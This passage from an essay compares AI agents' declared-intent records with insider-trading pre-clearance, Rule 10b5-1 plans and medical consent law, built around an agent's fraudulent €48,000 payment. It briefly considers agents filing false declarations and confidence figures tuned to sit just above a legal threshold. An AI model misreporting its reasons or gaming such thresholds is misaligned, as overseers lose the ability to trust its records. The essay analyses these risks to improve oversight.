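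Peizer could not use the defence because, as Honigsberg and Jackson explain, it does not cover a plan that someone adopts in bad faith or while aware of inside information. His plans were real documents with reliable dates, but they could not show what he knew when he signed them, so prosecutors had to prove that from other evidence. He also adopted the plans before the reform, so he did not have to certify anything or wait before selling. Under the current rule, he could not have sold under the second plan until long after the bad news was public.

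### Comparing the trader with the agent

| | Pre-clearance | Rule 10b5-1 plan | Declared-intent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in advance | Security and amount; often a certificate about inside information | Amount, price and date, or a formula | Goal, reason and confidence |
| Who else decides | A compliance officer | Nobody under the SEC's rule, but companies generally require approval | The operator's software, or a person for some actions |
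| Outside record | Broker's confirmation | Broker's confirmation | Only if the operator arranges one |
| Risk to the author of a false statement | Dismissal, fines, prosecution | The same, and loss of the defence | None for the agent |

A compliance officer is useful mainly because they know things that aren't in the request. In the payment case, the equivalent would be a person or program that has the supplier's earlier bank details and can stop the €48,000 transfer however well the agent explains it. An operator whose rules consider only the agent's declared category and confidence resembles a firm that approves any trade that comes with a signed certificate. The broker's confirmations, like agents' logs, can also be incomplete, since an employee can trade through an account that the firm doesn't know about.

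A larger difference is that an employee who signs a false certificate risks their career and, if they trade on inside information, prison. That prospect presumably deters many employees, although it did not stop Peizer, and it cannot deter an agent. A legislature could penalise the operator for an agent's false declarations, but the operator did not write them and may have had no practical way to know that they were false.

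If the operator has saved everything an agent received, an investigator can establish exactly which emails and account numbers the agent had before it paid. Establishing what an executive knew is harder, because prosecutors have to infer it from messages, meetings and witnesses. Saved inputs can disprove a declaration that the agent had received no warning, though they do not show how it used the information.

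A waiting period is also less useful for agents. It works against insider trading because inside information loses its value once the company publishes it, but a fraudster's account number is still wrong after 90 days. Holding payments to changed accounts for a day would help only if somebody used that day to call the supplier.

Agents can also take more actions than any compliance department could review. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) estimates that Rule 17j-1 covers about 70,000 people and 14,567 organisations, which together produce 109,344 reports, requests and other responses a year. These take an estimated 428,708 hours, an average of nearly four hours each. A company with 50 agents that each took 400 actions a day would reach 109,344 actions in less than six days. People who approve many requests also tend to become less attentive.

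Some investment firms were using software to approve trades automatically in 2004, according to the SEC's release. Software can check whether a company is on a restricted list without relying on the employee's honesty, and it could check payees as fast as an agent is likely to need. A stated reason is harder to check, so automating the approval does not make the declaration more reliable.

### If declarations became a legal defence

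Experience with Rule 10b5-1 suggests that if a legislature gave operators a defence whenever their agent had declared a legitimate purpose and a confidence of at least 0.80, operators would adjust their agents to produce declarations that qualified. An honest seller may want to sell as soon as the rule allows, so the move to sales just after 90 days is not suspicious in itself. A cluster of confidence figures just above 0.80 would be harder to excuse. If an agent declared a confidence between 0.80 and 0.82 for 300 payments and between 0.77 and 0.79 for only five, an auditor should suspect that the threshold was influencing the figures.

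The legislature could copy the reform's conditions, for example by denying the defence if the agent departed from the declared payee or amount, or if the operator discarded declarations for actions that it cancelled. Those conditions would limit some manipulation, but they would not expose a false reason that fits the action, just as a plan with the right amounts and dates did not reveal what Peizer knew.

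Rule 10b5-1 also contains a defence for organisations that does not depend on a prior declaration. An organisation can show that the individual who made the investment decision did not know the inside information, and that it had reasonable policies to prevent illegal trading. A similar defence for operators of AI agents, based on reasonable policies, would reward them for controls such as checking changed bank details rather than for well-written declarations.

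Such policies can also create obligations. The SEC accused Matthew Panuwat, a biotechnology executive, of trading another company's shares on his employer's confidential information. Honigsberg and Jackson explain that the employer's insider trading policy helped establish the duty he had allegedly breached. By analogy, if an operator wrote a rule requiring a call to the supplier and then let its agent ignore it, a claimant might quote the rule in court.

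## Medical consent forms

An executive both writes a trading plan and relies on it, whereas a hospital writes a consent form for the patient to sign and may later produce the signature in court. The manager in the payment case was in much the same position as the patient, since software wrote the summary and the manager only clicked to approve it.

Informed consent requires that a doctor disclose what a treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives, that the patient understand this, and that the patient agree without pressure. The signed form is evidence that these things happened. Bernat and Peterson wrote in a surgical journal that consent lies in "the process of dialogue with the surgeon", as quoted in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

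### Consent "in form only"

Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Chatterton v Gerson* summarises a 1981 English case in which a doctor operated twice on a painful scar left by a hernia operation. The pain continued, and the patient also lost feeling in her right leg and foot. She argued that her consent was invalid because nobody had warned her about numbness.

The court disagreed. A patient who has not consented can sue for battery, meaning unlawful physical contact, but consent is real if the doctor has explained the procedure "in broad terms" and has not withheld information in bad faith. Failing to warn of a particular risk could still be negligence. To win on that ground, the patient had to prove that she would have refused the operation had she been warned, and she could not.

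If a patient signs a statement that a doctor has explained the operation, but nobody has, the judge also said, the signature is no defence to battery because the patient has consented "in form only". The court therefore has to find out what the doctor actually said.

Doctors have owed a much stricter duty in negligence to tell patients about the risks of treatment since the UK Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not routinely mention this risk because she thought patients who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was seriously injured.

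The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

The judges held that whether a risk is material cannot be reduced to percentages. The chance of a nerve injury to the baby was only about 1 in 500, but a baby's shoulders getting stuck is also an emergency for the mother, and a planned caesarean would have carried very little risk for either of them. By the same reasoning, the manager would have learned little from seeing the agent's confidence of 0.93. The manager needed to know what might be wrong with the payment and that a phone call could settle it.

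The court also rejected the idea that doctors need only answer questions, since a patient "may not know that there is anything to ask about". Similarly, the manager could hardly have asked about new bank details that the screen did not show. A doctor also cannot meet the duty by overwhelming the patient with technical information or by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form". A screen that displayed every field of the agent's record would probably fail because it would overwhelm the manager in the same way.

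Montgomery still had to prove that a warning would have changed her decision. The trial judge had rejected Montgomery's own evidence on this, partly because hindsight might have influenced it. The Supreme Court relied heavily on the obstetrician's evidence that diabetic patients would choose a caesarean if they knew the risk. If the company argued that its manager would have stopped the payment after a proper warning, hindsight might influence the manager's testimony too. Records of what the manager did after earlier warnings would be more convincing.

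### When a signature creates a presumption

Some US states give a signed form a fixed legal effect, provided that it has the required content.

| | What the signed document must contain | Legal effect | What the patient must show to overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The risks on an official list for that procedure, with the signatures of the patient and a witness | Presumption that the doctor met the duty to disclose | That the consent is invalid, for example because of a forged signature |
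| Washington: consent form | The treatment, expected results, alternatives and serious risks, in language the patient could be expected to understand | Prima facie evidence of informed consent | That informed consent was more likely than not absent |
| Washington: acknowledgement of shared decision-making | The decision aid used, and statements that the patient understood and could ask questions | Prima facie evidence of informed consent | The same, by clear and convincing evidence |

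The Texas list comes from a panel of seven doctors, three lawyers and three members of the public. Under the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, the panel decides which procedures require a warning, which risks doctors must disclose and in what form. Conversely, if a doctor fails to disclose the listed risks, the law presumes negligence, though the doctor can rebut this by showing, for instance, that there was an emergency.

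The Texas presumption is rebuttable but very hard to rebut in practice. In *Earle v. Ratliff* (Hecht, 1999), the state's Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the statute to the case of a freight handler who was in constant pain and unable to walk after two back operations. Before the second, he had signed a form with the six risks on the official list for spinal surgery, but his expert thought the surgeon should have disclosed others. The court held that this opinion could not rebut the presumption, because otherwise doctors who followed the list would have no protection whenever an expert proposed an additional risk. The patient could attack only the validity of the consent, for example by proving that he had lacked the mental capacity to sign.

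The patient could still sue over the second operation itself, which his expert considered medically unwarranted. Consent to the risks of an operation does not excuse a surgeon who should not have performed it. Similarly, a manager's approval of a payment should not by itself excuse a vendor whose agent was defective.

Washington's rule leaves more room for dispute. Prima facie evidence is enough to establish a point unless the other side disproves it, and Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.70.060* does not limit patients to attacking the validity of the signature. A patient could bring evidence that the conversation described in the form never took place. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* (2011), the patient has to prove four things to win:

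- the provider did not inform them of a material fact
- they consented without being fully aware of it
- a reasonably prudent patient would not have consented with that information
- the treatment caused an injury

The third requirement differs from the approach in *Montgomery*, where the court asked what this particular mother would have done.

Washington State gives stronger legal protection to doctors who use shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient discuss the options using a decision aid, such as a video or booklet, that an approved body has certified or assessed. This rewards a better process, but the hospital proves that the process was followed with another signed statement. A patient who signs a consent form without reading it may well do the same with this statement. The outside check on the decision aid is the more reliable safeguard because it does not depend on the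 patient's attention.

Washington also prohibits patients from using the absence of a form as evidence that they did not give informed consent. A signed form can therefore help a doctor there without a missing one counting against them, whereas a manufacturer in the EU faces presumptions about missing logs.

### What the forms contain

Where the law does not fix the content of consent forms, hospitals often leave out basic information. Bottrell and colleagues (2000) analysed 540 forms from 157 US hospitals. The Hospitalist's *Consent Forms* reports that 96 per cent described the nature of the procedure, but only 26 per cent covered all four basic elements: the procedure, its risks, its benefits and the alternatives. Another 35 per cent covered three of the four, and 2 per cent covered none. A US government review, *Section H. Role of the Patient*, adds that 87 per cent mentioned risk in general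 terms, but fewer than half gave specifics.

Those forms are more than 25 years old, but a newer study from Spain found similar gaps. *Nursing Roles in the Quality of Information in Informed Consent Forms* (García-Álvarez and García-Sánchez, 2024) examined forms for non-surgical procedures at one county hospital. None met all the formal criteria, 84 per cent did not mention alternatives, and 78 per cent were difficult to read.

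A doctor can explain in person what a form omits, so an incomplete form does not prove that the patient was uninformed. But the doctor may omit the same information in conversation. *Surgical informed consent practice and associated factors among adult postoperative patients* found that 307 of 310 surgical patients at public hospitals in Mekelle, Ethiopia, reported that they or their families had signed a form. An auditor who counted signatures would have given these hospitals a score of 99 per cent. Yet only 47 patients recalled hearing whether there were alternatives to surgery, and about 56 per cent recalled hearing about possible complications.

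### What patients understand after signing

Most studies find that many patients do not understand what they have agreed to. *Informed consent* (2009), a systematic review, found adequate overall understanding in only 6 of 21 studies of surgical patients, and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14.

Some of this may be forgetting. A patient can understand a risk when signing and forget it within a month, so poor recall does not prove that the consent was uninformed. Patients also remember some things much better than others. In *Effect of informed consent on patients undergoing gastrointestinal surgery*, 94 per cent of 414 patients could fully recall their diagnosis, but only 56 per cent could fully recall the possible complications.

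In *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025) asked patients at a clinic in Leipzig to name the planned type of anaesthesia, one of its risks, and any alternatives that had come up. Of the 366 patients whose answers the researchers could classify, 197 (54 per cent) got at least one of the three wrong. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for these results because the patients had just had their consultation with an anaesthetist.

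The anaesthetists believed that the patient had understood in 94.4 per cent of the cases with a wrong answer and in 95.3 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so an anaesthetist's belief that a patient had understood was almost worthless as evidence that the patient could answer all three questions. The consultations were about equally long in the two groups, at 16 and 17 minutes. This is a reason not to treat the time a request spent on a manager's screen as proof that the manager understood it, although a very short time could still show that the manager had not read it.

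Patients are not reliable judges of their own understanding. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies of people who had agreed to take part in medical research. In one, 51 per cent rated their knowledge of the study as high, but only 14 per cent scored highly on a test. When a manager approves an agent's request, a tick-box saying "I have read and understood this request" would therefore add little evidence that the manager understood it.

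### Asking people to explain it back

*The use of e-consent in surgery and application to neurosurgery* (Mirza, Khoja and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 63 studies of videos, apps and other electronic aids, including 44 randomised trials. Patients who used these aids generally learned more than those who had only the usual conversation or leaflet. In one American trial, patients who watched a video scored 78.5 per cent on a test, against 65.4 per cent for those who had a standard discussion. The gains can fade, as in a Japanese study where average scores rose from 8.7 to 12.4 out of 15 after patients watched a DVD, then fell to 10.3 within three months.

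Changing the form has less consistent effects. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* describes a British project in which adding a form written for a particular knee operation raised patients' understanding from 57 to 81 per cent. But in a randomised trial with 100 prostate patients, a procedure-specific form improved estimates of only one risk, that of needing another operation.

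"Teach-back", in which the doctor asks the patient to explain the procedure and corrects any mistakes, is probably the most useful method for evidence. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a systematic review in which interactive methods, particularly those with such feedback, appeared to work best. Temple Health's *Appendix A* describes a study of 204 older patients, 40 per cent of whom had low literacy. At first, 28 per cent answered every question correctly, but 80 per cent did so after a second round of teaching.

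Teach-back also produces a different kind of record, because a patient's correct answer is direct evidence of what they knew before the operation. An approval screen could include a similar question for the manager, such as "How does this account differ from the one you paid last time?" A correct answer would be much better evidence of what the manager knew than a click. If 3 of a company's 400 monthly payments went to changed accounts and each question took two minutes, answering would take six minutes a month. Asking about all 400 would take more than 13 hours, and managers would probably start answering mechanically.

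Doctors have been slow to adopt the method even where it takes little effort. In a 2021 survey cited in the same review, only 17 per cent of hospital residents routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

### Notes, worksheets and lawsuits

A note a doctor makes at the time of a conversation may be more persuasive than a standard form. Medical Independent's *The definition of consent* (2022), an opinion article from Ireland, argues that doctors should discuss the material risks at a clinic visit and record them in the notes. Patients almost always complete the form on the day of surgery, and adding the risks at that point may suggest that nobody had mentioned them before. Similarly, if a company added a warning to its payment record minutes before the money left, the timing could suggest that nobody had raised the risk earlier.

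Bottrell would go further and have doctor and patient complete a worksheet in the patient's own words, arguing in *Informed consent forms are a 'waste of paper'* that this "shows you really did it". For the supplier payment, the equivalent would be a note such as "Called the supplier on the number from our 2024 contract, spoke to accounts, they have not changed banks". An investigator could check this against phone records, and writing it would have stopped the fraud.

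It is much less certain whether better records change the outcome of lawsuits. Bottrell suggests in Relias Media's *Universal consent forms raise questions of ethics* that poor forms may cause more legal trouble than they prevent. The judges in *Montgomery* thought patients who knew the risks and made their own choice might be less likely to sue. Both views are plausible, but neither rests on a count of claims or verdicts. Mirza and colleagues expect electronic consent to reduce legal problems, but their review excluded complaints as an outcome. Simple comparisons of hospitals would also be hard to interpret, because doctors who keep careful notes may communicate better in other ways.

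### A consent rule for agents' actions

A legislature could adapt the Texas approach for payments made by agents. An official list might require the approval screen to show the payee's account number, any change since the last payment, where the new details came from, and whether the bank could recall the money. If the manager approved a screen showing all of this, a court would presume that the vendor had given adequate warning. The same presumption without a list would have protected the vendor in the payment case, even though the screen left out the account number.

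The list would need frequent revision. The Texas panel reviews new procedures at least once a year, which may suit surgery, but criminals can change their methods within weeks. If courts followed *Earle v. Ratliff*, a vendor that displayed every listed item could keep quiet about a new type of fraud it already knew about. Under Washington's weaker presumption, the company could argue that the vendor should have warned it anyway, but vendors would have less certainty.

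### The person who bears the risk

A consent form records the patient's decision about an operation. A declared-intent record mostly contains an account by the system that is about to act, so it is closer to a surgeon's note explaining why an operation is necessary. Such a note can be useful evidence of what the surgeon considered, but no court would accept it in place of the patient's consent. Likewise, no court would accept an agent's entry that "the manager approved" in place of the manager's own approval.

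A patient who signs a consent form accepts a risk to themselves, but even someone who genuinely approves an agent's action may have little to lose. The comparison is fairly close when a home user lets an agent delete old files, because the user's own photographs are at risk. When a recruiter approves an agent's list of rejected job applicants, the applicants bear most of the risk without having agreed to it. The recruiter's approval can show that the employer authorised the rejections, but it cannot count as the applicants' consent.
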